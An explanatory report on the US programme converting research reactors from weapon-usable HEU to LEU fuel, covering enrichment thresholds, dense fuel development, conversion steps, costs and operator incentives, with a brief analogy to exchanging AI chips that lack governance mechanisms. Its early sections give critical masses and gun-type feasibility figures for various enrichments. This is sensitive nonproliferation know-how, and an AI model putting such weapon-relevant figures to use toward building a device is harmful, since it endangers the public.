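# Converting research reactors from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium, and whether AI chips could be exchanged the same way

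## Why research reactors used weapon-usable uranium and why the United States set out to replace it

Research reactor conversion replaces highly enriched uranium (HEU), a reactor fuel that can also be used in nuclear weapons, with low-enriched uranium (LEU), which is very hard to use in a bomb. The United States has led the effort since 1978, and the Department of Energy's RERTR Program, which began it, counts more than 70 converted reactors. Many of them were in other countries, where the United States could not order the change, so their operators had to agree to give up a fuel that served them well.

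Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. According to NTI's *Nuclear 101*, only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that slow neutrons can split. Enrichment raises this share. Commercial power stations mostly run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5%. Uranium enriched to 20% or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and HEU at 90% or more is weapon-grade. Uranium enriched to less than 20% is low-enriched uranium (LEU). Converted research reactors typically use LEU at 19.75%, which is as close to the limit as fuel makers can practically get.

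Operators run research reactors to produce neutrons rather than electricity. *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*, a secret 1954 memorandum from the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran both the American bomb and reactor programmes, lists uses that still largely apply. They include making radioisotopes for medicine and agriculture, treating patients with neutron beams, probing the structure of solids and testing how materials stand up to radiation. Most of this work calls for a high neutron flux, meaning many neutrons crossing each square centimetre every second. Enriched fuel gives a high flux from a small core at low power, and so at low cost. Argonne National Laboratory (2000) put the world total at about 250 research and test reactors in 57 nations.

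### Why HEU is the easier material for a crude bomb

A nuclear explosive needs more than one critical mass of material, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The builder keeps the material in smaller pieces and then brings them together quickly. In the simplest design, the gun type, a charge fires one piece of uranium into another. The Hiroshima bomb worked this way, with uranium enriched to about 80%, and the United States saw no need to test the design first. *A Comprehensive Approach to Elimination of Highly-Enriched-Uranium From All Nuclear-Reactor Fuel Cycles* (von Hippel, 2004) reports that South Africa later built gun-type weapons with a programme of about 100 people, only about 20 of whom made the devices.

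Plutonium does not work in a gun-type bomb because it gives off so many neutrons that the chain reaction would start before the pieces had come together, and the device would fizzle. A plutonium bomb therefore needs implosion, in which shaped explosives crush a metal sphere from all sides at once, and that is much harder to design.

LEU has the same trouble as plutonium, for a different reason. Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, worked out the odds for a gun that takes one millisecond to close. Uranium-238 atoms occasionally split by themselves, at about 6.8 fissions per second in each kilogram, some 1,200 times the rate of uranium-235. If λ is the number of such fissions per second in the whole mass and t is the assembly time, the chance that none occurs is

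P = exp(−λt).

A critical mass of 93% enriched uranium, with no neutron reflector around it, weighs about 53 kg. It undergoes about 26 spontaneous fissions a second, so a gun-type weapon that assembles it in a millisecond has a 97.5% chance of finishing before one occurs. At 19.75% enrichment, the critical mass is about 782 kg, most of it uranium-238, and it undergoes more than 4,000 spontaneous fissions a second. The chance of a millisecond without one falls to 1.4%. Glaser's figure is too high for LEU, because a gun would take longer to move so much metal.

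Few research reactor cores held enough uranium for a bomb. Most of those that needed regular refuelling contained between 1 and 10 kg of uranium-235, and a gun-type weapon takes about 50 kg. The fuel stored beside the reactors was the larger worry, because operators kept fresh fuel in reserve and let spent fuel pile up in cooling ponds for decades. After a reactor has consumed 40% of the uranium-235 in weapon-grade fuel, the remaining uranium is still about 81% enriched, and Glaser judged it good enough for a gun-type device if a thief could purify it chemically. The radiation that makes spent fuel deadly to handle also fades over the years. *Global Cleanout*, by Glaser and von Hippel, cites a 2004 US government estimate that 128 research reactors and associated facilities worldwide had at least 20 kg of HEU on site.

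Many of these places had weak security compared with a weapons plant. Campuses and city laboratories are usually open, and Glaser and von Hippel (2002) pointed out in *On the Importance of Ending the Use of HEU* that research reactor fuel elements are also easier to carry off than those of a power station. The recorded thefts have been small. In 1992, police on an unrelated investigation caught a worker at a Russian fuel factory in Podolsk who had stolen 1.5 kg of weapon-grade uranium over tens of trips, each time taking too little for the plant's accounting to detect. Iraq came closer to a bomb this way than any thief did. In 1991 it planned a crash programme to seize 80% enriched fuel from its Soviet-supplied research reactor, which was under international inspection, and enrich it further in a small set of centrifuges.

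### Where the 20% line came from

Critical mass rises smoothly as enrichment falls, with no sharp change at 20%. That threshold began as a compromise over cost.

In 1954 President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace policy called for the export of small reactors, with fuel "of less than weapons grade". Nobody had decided what that meant. Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an answer in the memorandum on foreign reactors. Uranium below about 5% could not explode in any amount, he wrote, and advice from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory was that 10% material suited no practical weapon. Between 10% and 20% he would limit the quantity that any one country held, using a rough formula for the smallest amount that could yield one kiloton:

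M = 2 / C^1.7,

where M is kilograms of uranium and C is the fraction of uranium-235. It gives 31 kg at 20% and about 2 kg for fully enriched uranium. Building a bomb from the 31 kg would, in Hafstad's words, "require the utmost ingenuity".

He chose 20% over the safer 10% because the lower limit would have hurt reactor performance. American designs used 93% enriched fuel. Going down to 20% meant loading only 20 to 25% more uranium-235, while going down to 10% could double or triple the requirement, and the reactor's power would have to rise in proportion to keep the same flux. Governments kept the 20% enrichment limit but not the cap on quantity. Brown and Glaser note in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* that a typical 5-megawatt export reactor held 20 to 30 kg of 20% enriched uranium in its core, so a single refuelling would exceed the cap.

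A better technical case for 20% enrichment came later, and it depends on plutonium. Low-enriched fuel contains more uranium-238, which eventually becomes plutonium after absorbing a neutron. Lowering the enrichment therefore makes fresh fuel less useful to a bomb-maker but spent fuel more useful. Glaser looked for the enrichment that minimizes the combined risk. He modelled a 30-megawatt reactor running 300 days a year, held the uranium-235 density of its fuel constant, and calculated how much uranium and plutonium would pass through it at each enrichment. He then divided each quantity by its critical mass inside a thick beryllium reflector, reduced the uranium figure to account for its slower chain reaction at lower enrichment, and added the results. The total is roughly the number of critical masses that a year's operation would make available to someone able to build an implosion weapon.

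| Enrichment of fuel | Fresh uranium per year | Critical mass with reflector | Plutonium per year | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 30.6 kg | 11.7 kg | 0.08 kg | 3.90 |
| 45% | 61.6 kg | 35.6 kg | 0.52 kg | 1.16 |
| 30% | 91.1 kg | 68.7 kg | 0.77 kg | 0.65 |
| 19.75% | 135.6 kg | 143.8 kg | 1.07 kg | 0.45 |
| 10% | 254.6 kg | 753 kg | 1.80 kg | 0.47 |
| 5% | 463.4 kg | extremely large | 3.02 kg | 0.76 |

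The score is lowest between 15% and 20% enrichment, where it is almost 90% below the score for weapon-grade fuel. By these figures, 10% fuel is about as safe as 19.75% fuel, but 19.75% is preferable because the reactor works better with it. For a builder who can make only a gun-type bomb, plutonium is not counted, and the score falls from 0.86 with weapon-grade fuel to 0.002 at 19.75%.

Glaser's weights are openly simplified. Conversion is a strong barrier against thieves but a weaker one against states with centrifuges, because LEU fuel gives those states a head start on enrichment. Enriching uranium from 20% to 90% takes about three times as much work as enriching half as much uranium from 45% to 90%, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), but even a small plant could do either job quickly.

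The 20% line is under dispute again. Recent official documents call uranium enriched to between 5% and 20% high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), and developers of new power reactors want tonnes of it. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in the journal *Science* that uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon, and that several hundred to about 1,000 kg at 19.75% could match or exceed the Hiroshima explosion. They recommended a ceiling of 10 to 12% for power reactor fuel. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the argument unconvincing and thought it overlooked the harm a lower limit would do to nuclear technology. In January 2025 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation,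 said the agency was finalising plans for a National Academies study of the risks (IPFM, *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*, 2025).

The dispute matters less for research reactors. Kemp and colleagues themselves wrote that the small quantities in a single research reactor would not have made a practical weapon. The largest reactors are more of a concern, since Glaser's 30-megawatt reactor would receive several hundred kilograms of LEU within a few years. Even so, nobody in the dispute argues that HEU would be the safer fuel.

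### How HEU spread

Atoms for Peace exports began with LEU. In 1958 the United States dropped the 20% enrichment limit for foreign customers and began shipping weapon-grade uranium, and during the 1960s HEU became the normal fuel. Operators were building more powerful reactors and upgrading old ones, and they wanted higher flux and longer-lasting fuel. Raising the enrichment in existing fuel designs was easier than inventing denser fuels that would hold more uranium. Many reactors that had started on LEU switched to HEU, including some that did not need it. One Romanian specialist later attributed his institute's choice of HEU to "limited knowledge at that time".

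The U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2001) records exports of about 25.6 tonnes of HEU between 1957 and 1996, with a peak above 2,500 kg in 1967. Nearly all of it went to Canada, Japan and the countries of Euratom, the European nuclear community, but recipients also included Iran, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Using Nuclear Regulatory Commission data, Brown and Glaser put the total by 1978 at almost 18 tonnes, so most of the material had left the country before anyone set up a programme to replace it. The Soviet Union supplied its own customers with uranium generally enriched to up to 80%, and together the two powers exported reactors to about 40 countries.

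The United States did not keep good track of the HEU it exported. In 1976 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter told the Energy Research and Development Administration that "some time in the 1960s our attention wandered". GAO's *Obstacles to U.S. Ability To Control and Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* (1982) described the government's central computer record of HEU exports as incomplete and inaccurate.

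### From India's test to the conversion programme

In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada and the United States had helped to supply. HEU played no part in it, and LEU fuel would not have prevented it. But the test showed that a peaceful research reactor could feed a weapons programme, and American officials began to look harder at everything they had exported. The Carter administration announced in 1977 that it would avoid new commitments to export significant quantities of HEU, require the president's approval for any supply above 15 kg, and look for reactors that could change to LEU. The programme that followed has changed its name and its home several times:

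- In 1978 the Department of Energy started the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors programme (RERTR) at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Its task was to develop LEU fuel for the foreign reactors that the United States supplied, without serious loss of performance or safety.
- By the mid-1980s RERTR had taken in American reactors too. Later in the decade the Energy Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency each tried to leave the bill to the other, and work on denser fuels stopped around 1990 for lack of money. It resumed in 1996.
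- In 2004, after complaints from Congress about slow progress, the Energy Department combined conversion with the recovery of old fuel in the Global Threat Reduction Initiative (GTRI). Its list of target reactors grew from 105 in 2005 to 200 by 2010.
- In 2015 the work passed to the Office of Conversion in NNSA's Office of Material Management and Minimization.

RERTR's founders worried chiefly that governments would divert fuel. After the attacks of September 2001, the main fear was theft by terrorists, which made a neglected store of HEU in a friendly country seem nearly as urgent as one in a hostile country. By then, HEU was already in dozens of countries, and a ban on new exports could not recover it.

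AI chips raise a similar difficulty. Many chips already in use in data centres lack governance mechanisms, which are functions in a chip, its firmware or its server that let an outside party verify or limit where or how the chip is used. A rule for new chips would not apply to them. One option is to offer their owners an exchange, as the United States did with reactor fuel.

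## How low-enriched fuel does the work of highly enriched fuel

Low-enriched fuel can keep a research reactor running as long as highly enriched fuel can if the core still gets enough uranium-235, the isotope the reactor runs on. But low-enriched uranium is about four-fifths uranium-238, so the core has to hold several times as much uranium in total. Operators can rarely enlarge a core, so fuel makers have to pack the uranium more densely.

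### The fuel plate

Most research reactors hold their uranium in thin metal plates. *Using Low-Enriched Uranium in Research Reactors* (Travelli, 1994) describes plates 1 to 2 mm thick, each with a layer containing uranium between two layers of nearly pure aluminium (the cladding). Water flows between the plates through channels of about the same thickness. About twenty plates often form a fuel element, which operators load and unload as one piece, and about thirty elements form a core.

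The fuel layer, which engineers call the meat, is normally a compressed mixture of aluminium powder and a powdered uranium compound. The aluminium binds the uranium particles together and conducts their heat to the cladding, which keeps radioactive fission products out of the water.

Thickening the fuel layer makes only a little more room for uranium. If the plates grow thicker, either the water channels shrink or the element holds fewer plates and has less surface to cool. The most powerful reactors already force water through narrow channels at high speed, and their operators know from long experience how that geometry behaves. The National Academies explain that if a new fuel has the same cooled surface and channels, operators can keep relying on the existing analysis of how the core sheds heat. The core as a whole also has to stay the same size, because beam tubes, neutron reflectors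 and experiments stand in fixed positions in and around it. Some designs do change the fuel's shape. Designers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, removed the cooling fins from the plates of their reactor's planned LEU fuel.

### How much more uranium

To keep the same amount of uranium-235, the mass of uranium multiplied by its enrichment has to stay the same. For weapon-grade fuel at 93% and LEU at 19.75%,

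M(LEU) × 19.75 = M(HEU) × 93,

so the LEU must weigh at least 93 / 19.75, or about 4.7, times as much as the HEU. In practice the same amount of uranium-235 is too little. The National Academies multiply the ratio by a penalty factor, f, which runs from 1.2 to 2.0 depending on the reactor:

M(LEU) / M(HEU) ≥ (93 / 19.75) × f.

A kilogram of HEU therefore needs about 5.6 to 9.4 kg of LEU to replace it.

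Part of the penalty comes from the uranium-238. It absorbs slow neutrons that could otherwise split uranium-235, so the core needs extra uranium-235 to keep the chain reaction going. A core with so much uranium also absorbs slow neutrons quickly, so the remaining neutrons are faster on average and less likely to split uranium-235. *The Use of U3Si2 Dispersed in Aluminum in Plate-Type Fuel Elements* (Snelgrove, Domagala and colleagues, 1987) puts the extra uranium-235 needed for both effects together at 10 to 15%, slightly below the bottom of the National Academies' range. Part of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium that also undergoes fission, which offsets some of the penalty, but the simple rule does not include this.

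Other elements in the fuel also absorb neutrons. Molybdenum, an ingredient of the densest LEU fuels, captures about ten times as many slow neutrons as aluminium does.

The rest of the penalty arises when an operator raises the reactor's power. Power depends on the number of uranium-235 atoms and on the flux of slow neutrons that reaches them, so a core with more uranium-235 has a lower flux inside its fuel at the same power. The operator can restore the flux that users want by running at higher power, but the reactor then burns uranium-235 faster and needs a larger load to last as long between refuellings. The American and Russian programmes did not consider this remedy for their early conversions. The operators of the University of Missouri's reactor and of the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee plan to use it.

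### From mass to density

If the fuel layer keeps its volume, its uranium density has to rise by the same factor as the mass:

density(LEU) = density(HEU) × (93 / 19.75) × f.

If a reactor's HEU fuel layer contains 0.5 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre (gU/cm3), its LEU fuel needs 2.8 gU/cm3 when f is 1.2 and 4.7 gU/cm3 when f is 2.0. Silicide fuel, which contains a compound of uranium and silicon, is approved in the United States up to 4.8 gU/cm3, enough for this whole range. A reactor that starts from 1.3 gU/cm3 needs between 7.3 and 12.2 gU/cm3, and even the lower figure is well above the approved limit for silicide.

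The same calculation in reverse shows that silicide can replace an HEU layer of up to about 0.85 gU/cm3 in an unchanged plate where the penalty is light, and up to about 0.5 gU/cm3 where it is heavy. How easily a reactor could convert therefore depended a good deal on how densely its designers had packed the HEU. A fuel layer with plenty of aluminium had room for the extra uranium that LEU requires.

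The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Research reactor core conversion guidebook* (1992) gives an example of a complete core. Two teams, one at Argonne National Laboratory and one at the German company Interatom, modelled the same hypothetical 10-megawatt reactor. Each of its HEU elements had 23 plates and 280 g of uranium-235. One LEU design kept the same geometry and raised the uranium-235 to 390 g per element. The other used 20 plates with a thicker fuel layer and held 446 g.

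The 390 g design contains 39% more uranium-235 than the HEU element. At the enrichments used above, it contains about 6.6 times as much total uranium, which is in the lower part of the 5.6 to 9.4 range from the mass rule. The 390 g loading was more than the reactor needed, and both LEU cores ran considerably longer between refuellings than the HEU core.

Safety changed little and improved in some respects. In one simulation, the cooling pumps failed while the reactor was running at 11.5 megawatts. The hottest cladding reached 141°C with HEU and 142°C with LEU, far below its melting point of roughly 600°C. The inside of the LEU fuel ran about 20°C hotter because a layer with more uranium and less aluminium conducts heat less well.

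In a sudden power surge, the uranium-238 helps because it absorbs more neutrons as it heats up, which damps the chain reaction. Engineers measure such surges in dollars. One dollar is the point at which the chain reaction can grow without the small share of neutrons that emerge late. Argonne calculated that, with emergency shutdown working, the cladding would start to melt at 3.3 dollars over half a second in the HEU core and at 8.1 dollars in the LEU core.

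During the changeover, most operators replace a few elements at each refuelling, so the core contains both fuels for a year or more. LEU elements with much more uranium-235 than their neighbours produce more than their share of the power, and the hot spots in a mixed core are worse than in a core of either fuel alone. Operators of reactors that already run close to their cooling limits have to plan the position of each new element. One team replaced five or six elements at a time and finished after 351 days at full power, while another replaced two at a time and finished after 324. Both stayed within the safety limits at every step.

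### Fuels dense enough to do it

When the conversion programme began in 1978, plate fuels contained either uranium aluminide (uranium combined with aluminium) or uranium oxide. TRIGA reactors, built by General Atomics, use rods of uranium in zirconium hydride. The programme first raised the uranium density of these existing fuels as far as it could, then turned to denser compounds. The table's figures for the three older fuels come from Travelli. The last column applies the density rule to 93% enriched fuel with the smallest penalty, f = 1.2.

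| Fuel | Density with HEU in 1978 (gU/cm3) | Density after development (gU/cm3) | Densest HEU layer it could replace (gU/cm3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium aluminide | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.41 |
| Uranium oxide | 1.3 | 3.2 | 0.57 |
| Uranium-zirconium hydride (rods) | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.65 |
| Uranium silicide (U3Si2) | not in general use | 4.8 | 0.85 |
| Uranium-molybdenum, dispersed particles | not in general use | about 8 to 8.5 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
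| Uranium-molybdenum, solid foil | not in general use | above 15 | above 2.6 |

The third column mixes different kinds of figures. The silicide figure is a limit that a regulator approved, while the uranium-molybdenum figures are densities for fuels that have taken decades longer to develop. Snelgrove and colleagues describe the aluminide figure, 2.4, as the practical limit of manufacture.

A fuel maker who wants a denser layer can put in more particles or use particles with more uranium in them. The first method stops working when the particles fill 50 to 55% of the layer. The fuels volume of the IAEA guidebook gives the uranium in each cubic centimetre of particle as 4.5 g for aluminide, 7.0 g for oxide, 11.3 g for the silicide U3Si2 and 14.6 g for a second silicide, U3Si. Multiplying by the share of the layer that the particles fill gives the density of the fuel:

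density of fuel layer = uranium per cm3 of particle × particle share of the volume.

Aluminide at 2.3 gU/cm3 already fills 51% of the layer, so its uranium density can't go any higher. Oxide had more room for uranium, since the densest oxide fuel of 1978 filled only about 18%. Silicide reaches 4.8 gU/cm3 while filling about 42%, well below the limit, and would reach about 5.7 gU/cm3 at 50%.

The limit comes from the aluminium, which stops forming a continuous path for heat as silicide particles replace it. Aluminium conducts heat about 14 times as well as silicide, and Snelgrove and colleagues measured how quickly conductivity falls as the proportion of silicide rises. A layer with 14% silicide by volume conducted 181 watts per metre per degree. Conductivity fell to 78 at 32% silicide. At 46%, it was 59 in two samples and only 14 in another that had many more pores.

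Layers crowded with fuel particles are also hard to make. Manufacturers seal the pressed powder inside an aluminium frame and roll it out hot. If the fuel is stiffer than the frame, its ends come out thick, a shape fabricators call a dogbone, and there the cladding is too thin and the uranium beneath it too concentrated. Particles pressed against one another can also poke into the cladding. More plates fail inspection, and well above 55% the National Academies see a greater risk of failure in the reactor itself. A solid (monolithic) foil of uranium-molybdenum is not subject to this limit because it has no particles. The alloy fixes the foil's density, so a designer who wants more uranium in the plate has to make the foil thicker.

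### Testing silicide

The French atomic energy commission made an alternative to silicide by putting small wafers of uranium oxide into compartments in zirconium-alloy plates. This "caramel" fuel, enriched to only 7%, worked well in the French OSIRIS reactor, but makers of ordinary plates would have needed a completely new process to produce it. RERTR preferred silicide because fabricators could mix it with aluminium powder and roll it on the equipment they already owned, using much the same procedures as for aluminide.

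Experimenters began with small plates, 114 mm long and 50 mm wide. Between 1980 and 1987, they irradiated 39 plates of U3Si2 and 52 of U3Si, among others, in the 30-megawatt Oak Ridge Research Reactor. They took many of the plates far beyond normal use to find where they would fail. They feared swelling most. Fission leaves gas in the fuel, and if the gas collects in large bubbles, the plate can bulge and narrow its cooling channel.

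U3Si contains more uranium than U3Si2 and looked more promising, but its bubbles grew to uneven sizes and joined up. Heavily loaded U3Si plates swelled uncontrollably once fission had consumed roughly 65% of the uranium-235. In U3Si2, the bubbles stayed tiny, evenly spread and separate. Its particles swelled steadily, at the same rate as those of the aluminide fuel that reactors had used for years, and the swelling first filled pores left by manufacturing. The fuel layers of the low-enriched U3Si2 plates grew by no more than about 7%, even where 96% of the uranium-235 had been consumed. RERTR accepted the lower uranium density of U3Si2 in exchange for this stability. Travelli reports that full-size U3Si plates at 6.0 gU/cm3 remained intact in a French reactor until a little over half of their uranium-235 had been consumed, but that the programme judged the material unsafe beyond that point.

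The next tests used full-size elements. Three commercial fabricators, Babcock & Wilcox in the United States, CERCA in France and NUKEM in West Germany, each made two for Oak Ridge, with a nominal density of 4.75 gU/cm3. Three of the six stayed in the reactor until fission had consumed about 80% of their uranium-235 on average and 96 to 98% at the most heavily used points. At those points the plates had thickened by at most about a tenth of a millimetre, which is small compared with the normal manufacturing tolerance for a cooling channel.

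The plates from CERCA and NUKEM thickened more than twice as much as those from Babcock & Wilcox. Microscopy showed that traces of U3Si were the cause. The two European firms had heat-treated their ingots to get rid of free uranium, but the treatment had turned it into U3Si, which swells. Snelgrove and colleagues recommended dropping the heat treatment, and doing so also made the fuel cheaper.

The last test was a whole core. By March 1987 the reactor had run with 68 silicide elements from the three firms, moving through the core in the ordinary pattern, and all of them appeared to have performed flawlessly. Other experiments dealt with accidents and disposal:

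- Plates heated after irradiation blistered at 515°C or above, at least as high as for the HEU fuels then in use.
- Silicide reacts with aluminium and gives off heat, but only near the melting point of the aluminium and over several minutes. The whole reaction in one element would release about as much energy as the element produces in 5 to 9 seconds of normal running in a typical 2-megawatt reactor.
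- A plate with a hole drilled through it lost no detectable radioactivity after a week in boiling water.
- The Savannah River Laboratory showed that its neighbouring plant could reprocess the spent fuel. The Energy Department then agreed to take it on essentially the same terms as spent HEU fuel.

Nobody had measured how much radioactive iodine and caesium would escape from molten U3Si2 fuel, so the researchers inferred a range of 25 to 100% from other fuels. There were also no data on how well the fuel conducted heat after irradiation. *Performance of low-enriched U3Si2-aluminum dispersion fuel elements* therefore concluded only that the new fuel would do at least as well as the existing HEU fuels in reactors with power densities up to that of the Oak Ridge reactor.

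In July 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety evaluation report related to the evaluation of low-enriched uranium silicide-aluminum dispersion fuel* approved U3Si2 plates for research and test reactors at up to 4.8 gU/cm3. The commission relied mainly on reports from Argonne, which had led the fuel's development, but the evidence behind those reports came from several fabricators and from reactors in two countries. After this general approval, operators didn't have to prove the fuel from scratch, but each still had to show that it was safe in their particular core.

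The finding applied to the power levels used in the demonstration tests. *Report on U3Si2-Al dispersion fuel for high-power research reactors* (2020) describes renewed interest in using silicide fuel in more powerful reactors and at densities above 4.8 gU/cm3, and lists what researchers would still have to learn for either use.

### What counts as an acceptable substitute

A fuel that passes every test can still make a reactor perform worse or cost more to run. In 1980, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study of how to limit the weapons risks of civilian nuclear power, set criteria for how much of this was acceptable. The criteria, which the National Academies quote, allowed no reduction in safety margins or fuel reliability, and only "marginal" losses in reactor performance or increases in operating costs.

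The study did not define "marginal". It did give one measure of performance, the flux a reactor delivers per unit of power. By that measure, a converted reactor still performs worse than before, even if its operator restores the flux by raising the power. Raising the power also costs money because the reactor uses more fuel. The loss from conversion therefore has to be measured, as it was at the Portuguese research reactor, and is open to argument between the operator and the programme.

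The conversion programme turned the criteria into three tests of a fuel assembly:

- It is qualified if it has come through irradiation testing and a regulator could license it on that evidence.
- It is commercially available if an operator can buy it from a commercial manufacturer.
- It is suitable if it meets the safety criteria of the reactor in question, lasts about as long as the HEU fuel, so that the operator needs no more assemblies a year than before, and has no significant effect on performance or cost, so that the reactor can carry on with its mission.

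The operator and the regulator then had to agree to accept the fuel. According to the National Academies, these principles were meant partly to win operators' cooperation, and the programme gave performance a high priority from the start because it needed the support of the people who ran and used the reactors. The principles also gave operators solid grounds for refusal, because under the programme's own rules a reactor was not ready to convert without a fuel that passed all three tests.

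Even when a fuel is qualified and on sale, its suitability has to be settled for each reactor. By 1994 companies in Argentina, Canada, Denmark, France and the United States were making and selling the new fuels. Travelli estimated that these made conversion technically feasible for about 90% of the reactors that had used Western-supplied HEU when the programme began. For the other 10%, silicide fuel was available but could not hold enough uranium in the space provided.

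## What operators gave up and what they received

By the early 1990s most of the world's HEU research reactors could have run on a low-enriched fuel already on sale, but their operators still had to agree to use it. An operator that agreed gave up fuel it had already paid for, often with many years of use left in it. Its staff had to redo the reactor's safety analysis, and the reactor could stand idle for months during the change. The National Academies add that some countries valued the prestige of an HEU reactor. In return the United States and its partners offered analysis, fuel, disposal of the old fuel and other help, on terms that varied over time and by country.

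### The nine steps

The National Academies divide a conversion into nine steps. The table adds who usually did the work and who paid, based on GAO's audit for Congress *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004) and accounts of individual conversions.

| Step | Who did the work and who paid |
|---|---|
| 1. Officials and the operator negotiate, and the government agrees to consider conversion | Each party, with its own staff |
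| 2. Engineers study whether conversion is feasible | Argonne, at the US programme's expense, with the operator |
| 3. The owner or government formally decides to convert | The owner or government |
| 4. Engineers complete the detailed operating and safety analyses | The operator, with free help from Argonne |
| 5. The regulator reviews the analyses | The national regulator, sometimes with the IAEA |
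| 6. The operator answers the regulator's questions | The operator, with help from the same laboratories |
| 7. The regulator grants a licence | The national regulator |
| 8. A manufacturer makes the LEU fuel | The Energy Department paid for US universities. Foreign owners at first paid for their own, and later the US programme paid for some |
| 9. The operator loads the new fuel | The operator's staff, with Energy Department money at US universities |

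The operator can order fuel while the regulator is still reviewing the plans, so the eighth step overlaps with the ones before it. The sequence generally takes less than nine years if a suitable fuel already exists. Developing and qualifying a new fuel adds to that time.

Small reactors can convert much faster than larger ones. Work on Purdue University's one-kilowatt reactor began in August 2005, according to *Progress report on the conversion of the Purdue University reactor*, and NNSA (2007) announced the completed conversion in October 2007. *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (gHale, 2026) reported that Belgium's nuclear research centre had submitted a safety assessment for its larger BR2 reactor to regulators, which puts BR2 at about the fifth step.

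Even a quick conversion takes a lot of people. In *U.S. Domestic Reactor Conversion Programs*, Meyer and Woolstenhulme (2007) credited more than 100 people with converting two modest university reactors, at Texas A&M and Florida, and also thanked the campus police in Texas. Those credited came from the universities, the national laboratories, the regulator, the fuel makers and the firms that supply and move shipping casks. Meyer and Woolstenhulme wrote that the project tasks "can seem overwhelming".

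The nine steps do not include removing the old HEU, although that was the reason for converting. Texas A&M and Florida shipped their old cores away before they loaded the new ones. The University of Michigan, which carried out the programme's first American demonstration, loaded its first LEU in 1981 but still had spent HEU on site until October 1987. The National Academies judged that the threat from that fuel had hardly changed in those six years. Another American university converted in 2000 and was still storing its HEU in 2004. The operator was eager to get rid of it, but the Energy Department had no money to collect it until a group of reactor operators lobbied Congress for $2.5 million.

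### What a conversion cost

American universities had the easiest terms. According to Physics Today's *Recycled nuclear fuel keeps research reactor in business*, the Energy Department owns the fuel in their reactors and supplies and disposes of it at no cost to them. A university that converted therefore gave up no property of its own. Between 1984 and 2000 the department spent about $10 million converting 11 university reactors. GAO put the cost of each conversion at $400,000 to $1.6 million in 2003 dollars, mostly for making the fuel.

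The conversions then stopped, and in 2004 six more university reactors that could have used existing LEU fuels were still running on HEU. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules required them to convert only if the federal government paid, and it had not. The Energy Department had given the work a low priority because the reactors used so little HEU. The operators were willing to convert but in no hurry, since they did not think thieves were likely to target their fuel. One operator pointed out that even experienced staff needed almost two days to get at the HEU inside its concrete enclosure.

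Nobody was sure what the six conversions would cost. An engineer at the Energy Department's Idaho laboratory first told GAO $2 million to $4 million per reactor. Department officials then said $5 million to $10 million, explaining that four of the reactors used a type of fuel no American firm still made, so the department would have to buy it in France. They had no documents to support either estimate. The State Department thought the higher estimate was "much too high" and suspected the office in charge of inflating its figures to deflect pressure to spend money on conversions.

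Regulators had told GAO that only a lack of funding was delaying the conversions, and later events supported this. After the Global Threat Reduction Initiative took over the work, all six reactors converted between September 2006 and autumn 2009. Nuclear Engineering International reported the last conversion, at the University of Wisconsin. The Energy Department paid for it, and the university gained some useful research. *Reactor refuel is unique educational opportunity for nuclear engineering students* (Meiller, 2009) describes how graduate students analysed the new core for their master's theses and built computer models that would allow more precise experiments later.

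General Electric's test reactor in California could also have run on existing LEU fuel. A legal dispute between the company and the Energy Department blocked conversion money for years. In a March 2021 letter quoted by the campaign group SRS Watch, NNSA told the operator that no funds would be available that year to finish the conversion.

Foreign owners got worse terms. Argonne would study their reactors for free, and by 2003 the programme had spent $37 million on such analysis at home and abroad. But the owners had to buy the new fuel, which was the main expense. By 2004 the Energy Department had made only one exception, spending $4 million on LEU for a reactor in Romania in exchange for the return of Russian-supplied HEU to Russia. That bought only part of the fuel the reactor needed.

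### Fuel to match the life of the old core

Some reactors burned fuel quickly and needed regular deliveries, to which the United States could attach conditions. Others burned so little that the first core would last for decades, or for as long as anyone planned to run the reactor, so their operators did not need to ask the United States for more fuel.

In 2004, GAO counted 20 foreign reactors that ran on American HEU and could have switched to an existing LEU fuel, but 14 had no plans to. Most of these had plenty of HEU left, and their operators either did not want to pay for conversion or could not. The operator of Jamaica's reactor was among those willing to convert and expected LEU to improve the reactor's performance. But the fuel would have cost $1.5 million, more than the operator could afford, and the HEU it already had might last another 20 years.

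The Energy Department's own policy hindered conversion because the department could buy LEU for reactors that used Russian HEU but not for those that used American HEU. GAO recommended that the department consider offering operators more.

By 2008 the conversion programme was offering a new incentive for reactors that use fuel slowly. It would buy LEU fuel that would last as long as the HEU in the reactor, according to *The Conversion Program* (Staples and Creasy, 2008), a paper from the NNSA office in charge. An operator with 20 years of HEU left would receive enough LEU for 20 years.

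Service life is a sensible unit for such a trade, because the operator stood to lose years of running the reactor and the offer replaced those years. LEU contains much less uranium-235 than HEU, so an equal weight would have left the operator badly short.

An operator who accepted, however, ended up roughly where they had started, after giving up staff time and shutting down the reactor. Equal service life removed one objection but gave operators little reason to agree. The change in policy was also awkward for operators who had converted early. By 2004, 28 foreign reactors had converted or begun to while owners were expected to pay, and operators who had held out were now getting their fuel free.

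### Other inducements

Negotiators could offer more than fuel. The National Academies describe a "toolbox" of incentives built up from past cases, and recommend flexibility because each conversion is different. Some incentives addressed an operator's practical problems, and others a government's pride or suspicion.

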